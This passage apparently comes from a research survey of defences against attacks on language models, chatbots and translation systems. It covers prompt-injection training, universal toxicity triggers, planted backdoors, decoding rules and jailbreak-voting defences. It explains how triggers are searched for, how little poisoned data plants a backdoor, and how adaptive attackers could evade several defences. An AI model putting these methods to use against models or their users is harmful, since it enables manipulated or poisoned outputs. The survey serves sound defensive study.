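| Qwen3.6 27B, tool-using agent, one new attack | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

The two defences look equally good against fixed injections and differ only under the new attacks. Both the new loss and the stronger examples helped. For one attack on Llama, stronger examples with the old loss cut success from 89.1% to 29.2%, and the new loss cut it further to 12.3%. Average scores on six tests of ordinary ability stayed within about half a point of the undefended models' scores. The mean cost of a successful attack on the Qwen agent rose from $5.92 to $34.90.

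This is a better test than He and Glass's in two respects. An attack counts only if the model's actual reply carries out the injected instruction, and in the instruction-following tests nine judgements by three language models must all agree that it did. The test tasks also differ much more from the training data, which contained no tool use. But the main tests assume an attacker without access to the model's parameters, whereas He and Glass searched with full access. Chen and colleagues release their models' weights, so a real attacker would have them. They also report improved resistance to two white-box attacks in an appendix.

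Other developers report similar before-and-after figures on smaller models:

- Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (2026), in *TRACER*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems and cut the success of injections in retrieved text from 65.5% to 6.1%. The location of the injection made a large difference. The same attack worked 18% of the time as a follow-up message and 53% of the time in retrieved text, so a test in one location can miss much of the weakness.
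- *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) has an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model restate the user's goal and look for injections before it acts. Putting this request in the prompt of the untrained model lowered attack success only from 16.97% to 14.75%, and raised it on banking tasks. With training as well, success fell to 1.05%. Researchers who merely tell an LLM translator to ignore commands in the source text may therefore be getting little protection.

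In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's attacks on its own Gemini models. They report that many defences did well on a fixed set of attacks but failed after small changes to an attack, and that models that were better at following instructions were in some cases easier to attack. They conclude that adversarial training can make a model harder to attack without noticeably reducing its ability on other tasks, but that it is insufficient without further safeguards. Chen and colleagues note that production-scale training recipes remain proprietary, so outsiders can test the finished models but cannot establish which part of the training helped.

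None of this work tested translation, and the training goal may be wrong for it. Chen and colleagues train a model to answer as though the injected text were absent, but a translation model has to translate injected commands along with the rest of the source. A model that had learned to disregard commands might leave them out, giving an attacker a simple way to delete a line from the translation. Chen and colleagues consider processing such text as data to be a separate goal, and they expect other ways of building the training set to serve it better.

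## Removing trigger words from the input, tested against toxic and planted outputs

Developers can find the words in an input that cause a bad output and remove them before the model answers, which, unlike negative training, leaves the model unchanged. Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022) did this for DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on Reddit conversations, in *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) did it for translation and dialogue models whose training data contained planted triggers, in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*. Both teams tested against attackers who want a particular kind of output, but neither tested against attackers who knew about the defence.

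### Triggers that work on any message

A universal trigger is a short string that makes a model favour the attacker's output whatever text accompanies it. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, found such strings for several kinds of model. One trigger made a question-answering system answer "to kill american people" to 72% of "why" questions. Another made the language model GPT-2 write racist text after openings unrelated to race. Finding a trigger requires access to a model's parameters, but the triggers also worked on other models.

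Mehrabi and colleagues adapted the search to dialogue. It starts from a string such as "the the the the the" and keeps replacing words as long as this raises the total log-probability of a set $Y$ of toxic sentences:

$$\max_{t}\;\sum_{y\in Y}\sum_{i}\log P_\theta(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},t)$$

Here $t$ is the trigger. This search looks for one string that makes a whole set of sentences more likely, whereas He and Glass searched for one input per target sentence. The triggers it finds are gibberish, with an average perplexity under GPT-2 of about 10 million, compared with 39 for DialoGPT's ordinary conversation. A second version of the attack adds the trigger's own log-probability to the objective, which lowered perplexity to about 10,000.

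The fluent version of the attack gives DialoGPT the conversation so far and a single trigger word, and has it write ten candidate messages. Because a chatbot writes them, the messages mostly fit the conversation, and their perplexity averaged about 160. The attacker then sends one candidate, chosen by its toxicity score. Mehrabi and colleagues tried the most toxic candidate, the least toxic one that a classifier still flags, and the least toxic one overall.

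A filter that rejects any message with a perplexity above 1,000 would stop typical examples of the first two attacks but not the fluent one. Lowering the limit to catch messages at 160 would probably also block many real users who mention an unusual name or make a typo. Similarly, in research on text classifiers, *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) notes that simple heuristics catch ungrammatical triggers, and *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports successful triggers that look natural to people.

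The attacks that Mehrabi and colleagues call imperceptible are hard to notice only in the sense that they are fluent. The strongest fluent attack sends the most toxic candidate message. Its messages averaged 0.61 on Perspective API, Google's toxicity-scoring service, and the team counted scores of 0.5 or more as toxic. A toxicity filter on the user's side would therefore have caught many of them. Messages chosen for low toxicity averaged 0.10 and would have passed, but they were the least effective at provoking toxic replies.

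### Masking the words behind a toxic reply

The defence of Mehrabi and colleagues works on each reply before the user receives it:

1. Toxic-bert, a public toxicity classifier, scores the reply. If the reply passes, the chatbot sends it.
2. If it fails, an attribution method estimates how much each word contributed to the classifier's verdict and picks the reply word most responsible.
3. A second attribution method, built for dialogue models, picks the word in the user's message that did most to produce that reply word.
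4. The defence masks the user's word, the chatbot answers again, and the classifier checks the new reply. If it still fails, the defence masks another word.

In an invented example, a user writes "my brother is a clown, what should I buy him?" and the chatbot starts to answer that he is an idiot. The classifier flags the reply, the first attribution method picks out "idiot" in the reply, and the second traces it to "clown" in the input. With "clown" masked, the chatbot might suggest a book. But a user whose brother works in a circus would get worse advice with the word masked.

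Spell-checking and reconstruction also repair the input, but they process every message. This defence masks a word only after a reply has failed the check, so it leaves most ordinary conversation unchanged. The second attribution step requires analysing the chatbot. For closed models, Mehrabi and colleagues suggest running that step on a substitute and acknowledge that the protection might be weaker.

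### The test on 100 conversations

Mehrabi and colleagues had DialoGPT talk to itself in 100 conversations of ten turns each. Half began with a sentence from a dataset of neutral, encyclopedic topics and half with a sentence from Reddit. One side attacked on the third turn. Toxic-bert, Perspective API and a safety classifier from Facebook's researchers judged the replies, and people rated the conversations. The attacks drew a toxic reply about 20% of the time according to the human raters, and starting with a neutral topic gave no protection.

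The defence removed 100% of the toxic replies according to Toxic-bert, but this is weak evidence that it works, because the procedure stops only when Toxic-bert passes the reply. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had already warned in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* that a system tested with its own classifier will ["appear to be perfect"]. (This is not the Xu of the reconstruction method.) A more informative result is that masking one word was enough in every attack except the one with perplexity around 10,000, where it was enough in almost 90% of cases and the rest needed up to three words.

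The other two classifiers also recorded fewer toxic replies after every attack. The classifiers differed most clearly in a larger experiment, in which Mehrabi and colleagues applied one round of masking to GPT-2 on 100,000 prompts known to draw toxic text. The number of toxic outputs fell by 81% according to Toxic-bert, 31% according to Perspective API and 23% according to the safety classifier. By the two independent measures, most toxic outputs remained. Toxic-bert was the least sensitive of the three in their comparison, so many outputs that the others flagged would never have set off the defence.

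They also attacked DialoGPT with messages they wrote by hand and got a toxic reply in 10% of cases. One round of masking cut this rate by 70%.

Mehrabi and colleagues also tested whether knowing the trigger would be enough, by masking exactly the words that the attack had inserted, which a real defender could not identify. This removed 71% of toxic replies for the universal trigger and 77% for the version with the language-model term. For the fluent attacks, it removed 75% with the most toxic messages, 50% with the mildest flagged ones and none with the least toxic. The last two figures probably rest on very few toxic replies, since those attacks seldom worked. The words DialoGPT wrote after the trigger may matter more than the trigger itself, and a search for known triggers would miss them.

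None of the attacks was adapted to the defence. The attacker chose a message by how toxic the message itself was, without checking what the chatbot would say after masking. An adaptive attacker could run the complete system on each of the ten candidates and keep one whose final reply passes Toxic-bert but still offends a person. Perspective API could have scored the replies in place of a person, so this test would have needed no new components.

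### Changing the subject

Xu and colleagues had proposed a blunter method, in which the chatbot discards a flagged reply and asks whether the user would like to talk about something else, naming a topic drawn at random from 1,087 safe ones. The classifier also checks the user's message. They built this on BlenderBot, an encoder-decoder chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, and tested it on 180 dialogues in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke offensive replies. Three people judged each new reply.

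| System | Safe replies, hostile dialogues | Subject changes, ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot alone | 55.0% | none |
| With an earlier classifier | 78.2% | 4.9% |
| With a new safety classifier | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| With a classifier trained on hostile dialogues | 94.4% | 0.3% |
| The same, plus a sensitive-topic classifier | 96.6% | 4.8% |

Mehrabi and colleagues used changing the subject as a baseline and agreed that it stops nearly all toxic replies, but objected that it breaks the conversation. For each defence, three people rated each of 27 attacked conversations. Masking scored best for fluency and relevance, while changing the subject scored poorly on relevance. The sample is small, but the low relevance score is unsurprising because the replies were about random topics.

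This objection matters less in everyday use, because the disruption falls mainly on people who attack the chatbot and the few who set off the classifier by accident. With the classifier trained on hostile dialogues, BlenderBot changed the subject in only 0.3% of ordinary replies. Asked which version they would rather talk to, 47% of people chose the protected one and 53% the unprotected one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

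Changing the subject also leaves the attacker less control than masking does. After masking, the chatbot still answers the rest of the attacker's message, so the attacker can still influence the wording. When the chatbot changes the subject with a stock sentence, the attacker controls only when that sentence appears.

Xu and colleagues also trained the chatbot itself to change the subject, so that it would need no classifier once deployed. The best version gave safe replies in 78.3% of the hostile dialogues. Another version, which had this training from the start, changed the subject in 97.2% of its replies to Reddit posts but gave safe replies in only 68.3% of the hostile dialogues.

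The 94.4% comes from replaying old attacks. Crowdworkers had written the 180 dialogues while talking to various other models, and the best classifier had trained on about 5,000 dialogues from the same collection. In that collection, the odds of an unsafe reply rose by about 15% with each further utterance, which Xu and colleagues attribute to workers discovering the weaknesses of the bot they were talking to. An attacker facing the protected BlenderBot could learn in the same way, and a replay does not test for this.

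### Harmful replies that the classifier misses

Both defences act only when a classifier flags something, so an attacker can still trigger any harmful reply that the classifier misses. *Why So Toxic?* (2022) compares three classifiers with human judgement on 950 sentences from chatbot tests, using the majority label from three of the researchers for each sentence.

| Classifier | Share of toxic sentences it caught | Share of its alarms that were correct |
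|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 64% | 53% |
| Facebook's dialogue safety classifier | 27% | 78% |
| ToxicBert | 65% | 43% |

A defence built on ToxicBert would fail to act on about a third of the toxic sentences, and more than half of its interventions would be unnecessary. The ranking conflicts with that of Mehrabi and colleagues, who found the safety classifier the most sensitive of their three and Toxic-bert the least. The two teams used different texts and perhaps different thresholds, so a developer can't rely on either ranking for a new chatbot.

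*Why So Toxic?* also tests an attack aimed at such gaps, which needs no access to the chatbot under attack. A language model writes questions that look harmless but tend to draw offensive replies. DialoGPT gave toxic replies to 8.27% of these messages, and a safety filter lowered the rate to 2.93%. On the large BlenderBot, the filter cut the rate from 6.67% to 0.80%. In the same test, the attack with perplexity around 10,000 drew toxic replies from DialoGPT only 2.00% of the time, but the test counted only replies to non-toxic messages, which puts an attack with toxic wording at a disadvantage.

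Masking also assumes that particular words make a reply toxic, and Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when no single word does. In one of Xu and colleagues' dialogues, a user says he goes to the park to take people's belongings while they aren't looking, and the unprotected BlenderBot answers that this sounds like a lot of fun. No word in that reply is toxic, so a classifier that receives only the reply would have nothing to flag. Xu and colleagues' best classifier also receives the preceding conversation, and it did change the subject.

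The target "what is your password", which He and Glass's search got a model to produce in 2018, is a harder case. It contains nothing offensive, so even a perfect toxicity classifier should let it through. A defence that looks only for toxicity would not stop an attacker who wants a chatbot to ask for passwords, give a false refund policy or recommend a dangerous product. Negative training can at least train the model against such sentences, if the developers think of them in advance.

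### Triggers planted in translation and dialogue data

Sun and colleagues measured how much control an attacker gains by planting a trigger in the training data, which is known as a backdoor attack. For English-to-German translation, every planted example had the same four-word malicious output. For dialogue, the planted replies were about 134,000 different lines from films, each containing words from a hate-speech dictionary.

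They used four kinds of trigger. The simplest is a rare string such as "cf", inserted at a random position. The second is a particular sentence structure, and the third is a particular combination of synonyms. The last, called triggerless, uses normal sentences that are close in meaning to the input the attacker wants to affect, so the text contains no special marker.

One planted example for every 100 clean ones was enough to make a translation model output a malicious sentence chosen by the attacker. On the larger dataset, outputs for inputs containing "cf" scored 97.1 BLEU against that sentence. The score on clean text fell only from 27.3 to 27.1, so an ordinary quality check would not have revealed the attack. The attacks on finished models described earlier gave far less control over a whole sentence, but here the attacker has to choose the sentence before training.

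A simple way to detect a trigger is to delete one word at a time and watch for a drastic change in the output. This works for translation but not for dialogue, where harmless changes to the input can alter the answer. Sun and colleagues' dialogue model answered "David" to "what 's your name?" and "John" to "what is your name?".

Their solution uses a second model, trained on clean data to predict the input from the output. Let $x$ be the input and $y$ the output, and let $x'$ be a slightly changed input, with a word deleted or the sentence paraphrased, that gives the output $y'$. The score is

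$$\text{Score}(x)=\frac{1}{|x|}\,\big|\log p(x\mid y)-\log p(x'\mid y')\big|$$

where $|x|$ is the length of the input. "David" and "John" are equally good clues that someone asked for a name, so the score stays low. A planted sentence is a poor clue to the input. For instance, suppose an 11-word input contains "cf" and the reverse model gives it a log-probability of −60 after the malicious output. Deleting "cf" restores a normal translation and raises the figure to −15. The score is then 45/11, or about 4.1, while deleting a word from a clean sentence might give 0.1. If the score exceeds a threshold, the defence treats the input as poisoned and translates a modified version.

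The table shows results for the larger translation dataset, with one poisoned example for every two clean ones. ONION is an earlier defence that looks for words that make a sentence improbable, much like the perplexity filter discussed above. "Match" is the BLEU score against the malicious sentence.

| Trigger | Match, no defence | Reverse model: detected | False alarms | Match after | ONION: detected | False alarms | Match after |
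|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 99.9 | 98% | 2% | 2.2 | 97% | 7% | 3.0 |
| Sentence structure | 99.8 | 95% | 3% | 3.3 | 58% | 40% | 33.9 |
| Synonyms | 99.7 | 93% | 4% | 3.6 | 67% | 37% | 30.6 |
| Triggerless | 99.6 | 90% | 14% | 4.1 | 55% | 47% | 37.3 |

ONION worked only against rare strings. On triggerless attacks, it flagged 55% of poisoned inputs and 47% of clean ones, barely better than guessing. Its false alarms lowered the score on clean text from 26.9 to 14.6, while the reverse model lowered it only to 25.1.

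Detection rates for dialogue were similar, at 86% to 97%, apart from a reported 3% for sentence-structure triggers. The 3% is probably a misprint, because BLEU against the planted replies fell about as much for those triggers as for the others. For rare-string triggers, it fell from 4.13 to 0.40. BLEU is a weak measure here, since a chatbot can insult a user without repeating the particular insult in the test data. Counting replies that contained a word from the hate-speech dictionary would have measured the attack directly.

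The translation test was also easy for this detector, because the malicious sentence was always the same and had nothing to do with the source. The reverse model would therefore give the source a very low probability. If a planted trigger changed only "helps" to "arrests", the reverse model could still predict most of the source from the rest of the translation. Suppose it gives the source verb a probability of 0.5 with the correct translation and 0.01 with the wrong one. The log-probability then changes by 3.9, which gives a score of about 0.33 when averaged over a 12-word sentence, and an ordinary rewording might produce as much. Sun and colleagues did not test such a trigger, although it would be more useful to an attacker who wants the victim to believe the translation.

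The defence also needs clean data to train the reverse model. A developer with enough clean data could train the translation model on it and avoid the backdoor, so the method mainly suits people who use a model that someone else trained.

### Planted toxicity without a trigger

An attacker may instead plant toxic conversations so that a chatbot becomes offensive in general. Filtering the training data is the natural defence, but it again depends on the classifier. Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimus*, tested two commercial classifiers on three categories of toxic conversation. Perspective API caught 84.0% of one category and 19.65% of another, and OpenAI's classifier caught between 36.52% and 83.72%, depending on the category. Filtering alone never reduced a poisoned chatbot's toxicity to the level of one trained on clean data.

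The paper's own method replaces each flagged reply in the training data with a harmless one, then trains the model to prefer the harmless reply over the toxic one using direct preference optimisation, a loss also used in some defences against prompt injection. A Llama 2 chatbot gave toxic replies 13.1% of the time without poisoning and 59.6% with it. With Perspective API as the classifier and harmless replies written to fit each conversation, replacement alone cut the rate to 16.9%, and adding the preference training cut it to 7.7%. In the category that Perspective API mostly missed, replacement alone left the rate at 31.8%, and the preference training cut it to 19.0%. The training therefore generalised to some conversations that the classifier had missed, but the attacker kept the most influence in the category where detection was worst.

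Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) found in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* that adaptive attackers can significantly weaken several existing defences of this kind. Cheruvu and colleagues therefore rewrote the planted conversations to fool their classifier, and toxic replies still stayed at or below 1.8%. But the rewriting lowered the share of toxic conversations that the classifier caught by less than 3 points, so the test mostly shows that this attack was weak. Perspective API's failure on a whole category lowered detection far more, and an attacker could exploit it by choosing what to plant, without rewriting anything.

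## Changing how the output is decoded

A developer can also change only the rule that turns the model's probabilities into text. He and Glass concluded from their 2018 search that typical dialogue models gave around 10% of malicious targets enough probability to meet the sampling criteria, while greedy decoding produced very few. The 10% fits their results for plausible inputs on Ubuntu and OpenSubtitles (8.8% to 10.2% under the minimum criterion), though free search succeeded on more targets. If greedy decoding blocks attacks that work against sampling, switching to it would be the easiest defence.

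### Why greedy decoding produced so few insults

A word can meet the sampling threshold with a probability of about 1 in 51, so it may rank as low as 51st at its step. Greedy decoding outputs a sentence only if every word in it, and the end marker, ranks first. Dialogue models give their highest probabilities to replies that suit almost any message, such as "i do n't know", so a trigger input has to make the target sentence's next word more probable than the words of these replies at every step.

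To help test whether any input could make the Ubuntu model produce malicious targets under greedy decoding, He and Glass let its input vectors take any values, including ones that match no word. Greedy decoding then produced 7.2% of the malicious targets, compared with 95% of ordinary replies. When they searched over real words, greedy decoding never produced a malicious target from the Ubuntu model.

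In the other experiment, they trained a small model to predict the next English word, letter by letter, from the current one, and ran it on every possible six-character input, about 1.3 billion of them. It never output any of 500 malicious strings such as "hateyou", although 20% to 51% of its outputs, depending on the model type, were not real words. Because every input was tested, a better search method could not change this result. But the model had learned to write single words, so a run-together insult was a much more unusual output for it than a rude sentence is for a chatbot.

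Greedy decoding gave less protection when the training data contained insults. On OpenSubtitles, the few attacker-chosen outputs produced under greedy decoding included "shut up", "i 'll kill you" and "give me your money", all plausible lines of film dialogue. Greedy decoding also makes a chatbot dull and repetitive.

In translation, greedy decoding does not stop an attacker from changing a single word of the output. Ebrahimi and colleagues used it in all their mute and push attacks, so every success they report was against the same decoding method that resisted attempts to elicit insults in dialogue. A source sentence already makes most of its translation probable, so the attacker only has to make one word more probable than its closest competitor.

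### Chatbots that sample

A developer who wants varied replies has to sample, so the details of the sampling rule matter. In an invented example, the eight possible next words have probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.08, 0.05, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, and the attacker's word is the one at 0.02, just above He and Glass's threshold.

| Rule | Probability of drawing the attacker's word |
|---|---|
| Full distribution | 0.02 |
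| Temperature 0.5 | 0.0013 |
| Top-k with k = 5 | 0 |
| Nucleus with p = 0.9 | 0 |
| Greedy | 0 |

At temperature 0.5, the word is about 16 times less likely than before. If the same were true of each word in a five-word insult, the whole sentence would be roughly 900,000 times less likely. The two truncated rules exclude the word entirely.

He and Glass counted sampling hits only for the full distribution, so many of their hits might disappear under the decoding rules that chatbots normally use. Their search stops working on a word once its probability passes the threshold, whatever its rank, but an attacker could instead try to move each word into the top five. This would be harder than their search but easier than a greedy attack, and nobody has measured how often it succeeds.

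Sampling also lets the attacker try the same input repeatedly. An input that produces an insult once in 10,000 draws on average has about a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 attempts.

### Attacking one rule and scoring another

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked greedy decoding because following gradients through beam search needs a specially built decoder, but they scored their defended models with beam search. They note that correct gradients matter more for targeted attacks than for attacks that merely break the system.

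The mismatch probably made little difference for untargeted attacks. On the undefended French model, greedy decoding scored between 4.27 and 4.99 BLEU after gradient-chosen edits of a single kind, and beam search scored 5.36 after a mixture of the four kinds. Beam search therefore seems to have recovered at most one of the more than 30 BLEU points lost.

A push attack could be more sensitive to the choice of decoder. Suppose an attacked model has written "good" and gives "attack" a probability of 0.45 and "morning" 0.40, so greedy decoding picks "attack". If the sentence ends with probability 0.5 after "attack" and 0.9 after "morning", the two complete translations have probabilities of 0.225 and 0.36, and a beam of 2 returns "good morning". A test that builds attacks for greedy decoding and scores them with a beam would count this as a success for the defence, but an attacker who checked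 candidates with the deployed beam would keep searching. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not run push attacks on a defended model, so this mismatch did not distort any of their targeted results.

### Choosing the translation closest to the others

Greedy decoding and beam search both look for a highly probable output. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding instead draws a pool of translations from the model and returns the one most similar, on average, to the whole pool. For samples $s_1,\dots,s_n$ and a similarity measure $u$, the output is

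$$y^*=\arg\max_{s_i}\;\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}u(s_i,s_j)$$

This example uses four samples for the sentence about a policeman helping protesters. The similarity of two samples is twice the number of words they share, divided by the total number of words in both. "The policeman helps the protesters" and "The officer helps the protesters" each have five words and share four, so their similarity is 0.8. The table gives each candidate's average similarity in two invented pools that differ only in the fourth sample.

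| Candidate | Pool with an unrelated sentence | Pool with a wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| The policeman helps the protesters | **0.60** | **0.80** |
| The officer helps the protesters | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| The policeman is helping protesters | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Thank you for watching | 0.25 | |
| The policeman arrests the protesters | | 0.75 |

MBR decoding easily rejects the unrelated sentence, which shares no words with the rest, even if that sentence were the most probable output. It is much worse at rejecting the wrong verb. The translation with "arrests" ranks second, ahead of two correct translations, because it differs from the best candidate in only one word. If the pool also contained "The officer arrests the protesters", the wrong translation would tie for first place with only two samples in five.

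Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, compared this decoding rule with beam search (beam size 5) on Transformers, usually using 100 samples and chrF as the similarity measure. They expected the rule to help when beam search returns an output that is probable but unlike the other probable outputs.

Müller and Sennrich compared beam search with minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding after replacing between 0.1% and 50% of the reference translations in the training data with copies of the source sentence. With few copies, the two methods did about equally well. When copies made up 5% to 25% of the data, MBR decoding scored much higher, by more than 10 BLEU points for Arabic-to-German. With about 10% copies, beam search left the source untranslated around half the time, and MBR decoding did so less than 10% of the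 time. Müller and Sennrich call this setting artificial, since developers can easily remove copies from their data.

They also trained a German-to-English model on medical text and tested it on software manuals, legal text, the Koran and film subtitles. MBR decoding beat beam search on two of these four domains and produced fewer hallucinations, which they defined as translations with almost no overlap with the reference. The evidence for greater robustness to new domains is therefore weaker than the evidence on copies. On ordinary text from the training domain, MBR decoding approached beam search as the pool grew but did not beat it. It also reproduced the biases of its similarity measure, so sentence-level BLEU, for example, led to translations that were too short.

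Müller and Sennrich did not test any attacks, and there seems to be no published test of MBR decoding against a targeted attack. The copy experiment comes closest, because some of the training data taught the model an unwanted output. MBR decoding worked there because most samples were still real translations. In the backdoor attacks of Sun and colleagues, the trigger made the model output the planted sentence almost every time, so nearly every sample would probably be that sentence and MBR decoding would return it.

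The defence against a push attack depends largely on the similarity measure. Suppose the attacker has raised "arrests" to 0.40, while "helps" has 0.25, "assists" 0.20 and "aids" 0.15, and the rest of the sentence is fixed. A measure based on shared words treats the four verbs as equally different, so the output is "arrests", the most probable verb, as under greedy decoding. Suppose instead that a measure of meaning gives 1 to identical sentences, 0.95 to two whose verbs are near-synonyms, and 0.5 to a pair in which only one contains "arrests". "Helps" then averages 0.78 and "arrests" 0.70, so the output has the correct meaning although the model has split its probability among three words. An attacker who knew this rule would have to push "arrests" above about half the probability. Müller and Sennrich suggest learned measures such as COMET for future work, though with translation quality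 in mind.

### Returning translations that mislead a copier

Wallace and colleagues attacked commercial translation services using copies trained on the services' own translations. As a defence, they tried changing the returned translations to make them less useful for training such copies, without making them much worse for users.

A copier trains its model using the gradient of the loss on each translation the service returns. If $y$ is the service's normal translation of $x$ and $\theta$ the copy's parameters, that gradient is $g=\nabla_\theta L(\theta;x,y)$. The defence selects an alternative translation $\tilde y$ whose gradient $\tilde g$ has the lowest cosine similarity to $g$. The service has no access to the copy's parameters, so it computes the gradients on ten checkpoints of its own Transformer.

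For each sentence, the service generates 100 alternative translations, 20 each from beam search, diverse beam search, plain sampling, top-k sampling and nucleus sampling. It discards any whose BLEU score against the normal translation falls below a threshold of 70, 80 or 90, then returns the remaining one with the most misleading gradient. If no alternative passes, or the best one is less misleading than average, it returns the normal translation instead.

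Wallace and colleagues tested this on their own German-to-English system, with a copier who used the same architecture and source sentences. At one setting, the copy's BLEU fell from 34.5 to 32.7, while the defended system's fell from 34.6 to 33.8. They then used 400 sentences to build malicious nonsense inputs on the copy, and tried those inputs on the defended system.

| Threshold | BLEU between the copy's and the system's outputs | Share of attacks that transferred |
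|---|---|---|
| No defence | 69.7 | 38% |
| 90 | 63.9 | 32.5% |
| 80 | 57.8 | 29.5% |
| 70 | 53.5 | 27.0% |

The strictest version of the defence lowered the transfer rate from 38% to 27%, preventing 29% of the successful transfers. Some attacks transfer between any two similar models. Wallace and colleagues found a rate of 11.5% between two models trained on separate halves of the data. Using that as a rough baseline, they estimate that the defence prevents 20% to 40% of the additional errors that a copy makes possible.

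This is a modest gain given the drawbacks. Every user gets slightly worse translations, and the service must generate 100 alternatives per sentence and compute gradients for each. Generating them in parallel limits the delay but not the computation. A BLEU threshold of 70 also allows real errors. Replacing one word in the middle of a 12-word sentence leaves a score of about 73, so an alternative with "arrests" in place of "helps" could pass.

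The test also favoured the defence, because the service computed its misleading gradients on the same kind of network that the copier trained. Wallace and colleagues did not test the defence against a copier who used a different architecture or who knew about the defence. A copier who knew about it could send several slight variants of each sentence and train on the most typical translation, which might undo much of the effect. They measured transfer only for malicious nonsense, not for targeted flips, the attack that replaces a word with its antonym.

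The defence does nothing against an attacker who has the real model, because that attacker can compute gradients on it directly and doesn't need a copy, which the defence could mislead. Choosing among alternative outputs doesn't block a working input either, because the threshold only admits alternatives close to the model's own output. If the attack has made that output "I will bomb the country", most of the admitted alternatives will be very similar.

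### Voting over altered copies of the input

Newer defences combine several outputs, as MBR decoding does, but obtain them from altered copies of the input. An attack that depends on exact characters may fail on most of the copies. Robey and colleagues introduced this idea for chatbots as SmoothLLM in 2023, to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts built to make a model answer requests it should refuse. SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, collects the replies and follows the majority. If $\alpha$ is the probability that the attack fails on one altered copy, the defence holds with probability

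$$\sum_{j\,\ge\,N/2}\frac{N!}{j!\,(N-j)!}\;\alpha^{j}\,(1-\alpha)^{N-j}$$

according to the certificate in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), where $j$ counts the copies on which the attack fails. With ten copies, an $\alpha$ of 0.8 gives 99.4% protection and an $\alpha$ of 0.6 gives 83%. If $\alpha$ is only 0.3, the vote gives 15%, which is worse than answering a single altered copy. Voting strengthens whichever side already wins on most copies.

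The certificate therefore assumes that changing $k$ or more characters of an attack always breaks it. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes this assumption by allowing a small share of the altered copies to succeed. Both versions suit gibberish strings found by search better than fluent prompts, which a reader or a model can understand despite typos. Unlike the domain certificates of Emde and colleagues, neither covers every input.

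Random edits also make ordinary prompts harder to answer. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, say that methods which only corrupt the prompt often refuse harmless requests, while methods which only paraphrase it often let harmful ones through. Their defence does both:

1. It makes $N$ copies and randomly inserts, swaps, substitutes or deletes characters or words in each.
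2. It repairs each copy with one of seven operations, such as spell-checking, paraphrasing, summarising or translating.
3. The chatbot answers every repaired copy, and a judge labels each reply as a refusal or an acceptance.
4. If more than half are acceptances, the user gets an answer. Otherwise the system returns one of the refusals at random.

In the formula, an accepted request gets the model's reply to the original question without the attacker's additions. A deployed system receives only the full prompt, additions included, so an attacker whose request passes the vote would probably get the model's reply to that full prompt.

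They prove that the defence succeeds with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ if

$$\alpha\;\ge\;\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac1\epsilon}$$

With ten copies, the bound requires an $\alpha$ of 0.89 for 95% protection. The paper describes the bound as tight, but the exact sum above reaches 95% at an $\alpha$ of about 0.70. A further step assumes that $\alpha$ rises at least in proportion to the amount of random change, which may not hold for an attack written to survive paraphrasing.

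Lin and colleagues report that the defence beat earlier ones against three standard attacks and also held up against adaptive attacks. Evidence from a related setting is a reason for caution. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) tests randomised smoothing to protect the confidence scores of models that take images and text. Smoothing seemed to work against attacks prepared on another model. When the attacker also optimised over the random noise, smoothing failed in every case tested, although not all four models were tested this way. An attacker can adapt to a voting chatbot in the same way, by searching for prompts that succeed on most altered copies.

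Voting to refuse or accept does not carry over directly to translation, because the system has to translate whatever it receives. A developer could translate several altered copies of the source and apply MBR decoding to the results. This might stop a push attack that depends on an exact misspelling such as "FbeminisMin", provided the model can still translate the altered copies. The undefended character-level model of Ebrahimi and colleagues could not, since one random edit per word ruined its translations. Current LLM translators tolerate typos far better, but they also follow instructions written into the source. An instruction in plain words would survive spelling changes and paraphrasing in nearly every copy, so MBR decoding would favour the attacker's output.
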